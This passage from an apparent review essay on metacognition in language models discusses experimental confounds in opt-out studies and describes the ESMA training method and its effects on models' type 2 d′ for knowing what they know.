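In a multiple-choice prompt, a model can choose the opt-out letter because of response competition. Hampton prevented this in monkeys by having them choose whether to take the test before it appeared, but that control has no exact equivalent for a language model. The monkey had already studied the picture, so it could consult its memory before it saw the test. A model has to read the question to find out what knowledge it needs, and it begins to work out an answer as it reads. This is at least partly why Ashuach and colleagues could predict a model's success from its activity at the end of the question.

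Researchers can still separate the two outputs. Ackerman did this with a decision-only game, and most of the correlation with entropy remained. Park and colleagues separated them further by asking the model whether it knew the answer in a conversation where it never had to give one. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached a type 2 d′ of about 0.95, so competition between letters cannot fully explain why models decline the right questions.

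Neither design rules out competition earlier, inside the model. Ruling it out would take an intervention like the frontal disruption in monkeys, one that makes a model worse at choosing which questions to decline without changing its answers.

### Attempting the question before declining it

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Such a model can attempt a question, reach two conflicting answers, and then decline. The experimenter wanted a judgment made before the model tried the question but gets a retrospective one. The written reasoning may also contain signs of difficulty that any reader could spot, which makes them public cues.

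*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning changes how much information a model has in advance about whether it will succeed. The paper used activity from before the answer to predict whether GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, would succeed. The predictions got worse with greater reasoning effort. In general, the activity showed how hard a problem is for people more clearly than how likely the model was to solve it. One interpretation is that success increasingly depends on what happens during the reasoning, so there is less to monitor beforehand. Greater effort may also leave fewer failures, and these may be harder to predict.

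Reasoning does not make models consistently more cautious. In Cacioli's battery, DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, while DeepSeek V3.2, without extended reasoning, kept 98% of its answers on the calibration task. Alibaba's Qwen 80B without extended reasoning withdrew wrong answers 30 percentage points more often than right ones, but the reasoning version kept almost all its answers, and the difference was only 1.5 points. The models in each pair also differ in training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

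The simplest control is to forbid written reasoning, as Ackerman and Kumaran did in several experiments, but people seldom use models this way. Another control is to give the first model's reasoning to a second model and ask it whether the answer will be right. If the second model does as well as the first, the first model's decisions are no evidence of private information.

### Rewards the experimenter did not give

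Englund and Beran consider that the animal experiments have answered the reward-history objection. The objection applies again to language models, because the relevant rewards came before the experiment. Post-training may have rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" about obscure people and penalised it for saying so about arithmetic. The model could then decline the right questions out of habit. Delaying feedback, as Smith's group did with monkeys, would not rule this out, because the model already has the habit when the experiment begins.

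In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) say it remains unclear how post-training shapes metacognitive abilities. One sign that it matters is that four of the five models that kept nearly all their answers in Cacioli's battery were versions of Google's Gemini, though these versions may also share their initial training.

Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative, and Cacioli's study of open questions did this with Llama 3 8B. The model's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about trivia answers before post-training and 26% after. On a second question set, the figure rose from 15% to 16%. Post-training therefore changed the information in the model's token probabilities very little. It may have changed whether the model acts on that information, but the study did not test this.

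A more thorough control is for researchers to provide the reward history themselves. Park and colleagues did this with a method called ESMA, which trains a model to know what it knows:

1. Make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. Ask each copy trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answers.
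3. Give the copy one point for a correct answer and another if its claim to know, or not to know, matches the result.
4. Shift the original model's parameters towards those of the highest-scoring copies, and repeat.

Without the point for a correct answer, a model could score perfectly by getting every question wrong and always saying that it did not know.

ESMA raised type 2 d′ in all five open models. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before ESMA and from 0.89 to 1.02 after it, about the level of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the smallest Qwen model, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell by one percentage point, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

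The models could have learned to recognise the kinds of trivia they usually fail, or only how to respond to one particular wording. To check the second possibility, Park and colleagues let three Qwen models say "I don't know" instead of answering, which ESMA had never trained them to do. They measured the share of questions on which a model's use of this option agreed with both its separate claim about whether it knew and its actual result. That share rose from 29% to 60% in the middle-sized model, and the other two also improved.

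In their most interesting control, they taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, after which it got about half of the whole set right. Hampton recommends this kind of direct control over knowledge for animals. The topic and style of a question should reveal little about which half it came from. They then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. The model's d′ for the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although its training had never required it to say whether it knew these answers.

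The model may still have recognised the questions without checking whether it could answer them. Park and colleagues argue that familiarity is not a reliable cue here because the events are fictional, but teaching the questions would have made them familiar. Including some questions without their answers in the teaching material would show whether the model claimed to know those too.

Success that comes from training can still count as metacognition, depending on what the model has learned to respond to. Every monkey in the opt-out experiments learned through rewards when to decline, and Steyvers and Peters point out that training also makes people better at judging their own answers. A model that has learned to decline certain topics has learned something about questions. But if its claims about what it knows depend on whether it can retrieve a particular fact, they meet the first section's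 definition of metacognition. The experiment with fictional facts favours the second description, though the doubt about familiarity remains.

This is weaker evidence about what the models could do before ESMA. The training may have created a new signal, or it may have taught the models to act on one they already had. Two results are compatible with the second possibility. The untrained Qwen models' confidence was already slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in the smallest model, the largest 10% of the parameter changes produced about three quarters of the gain in d′. A better test would be to train a classifier on the model's activity before ESMA. If the classifier predicted the model's errors as well as the trained model's own claims do, then the model already had the information before ESMA, and the training mainly improved control.
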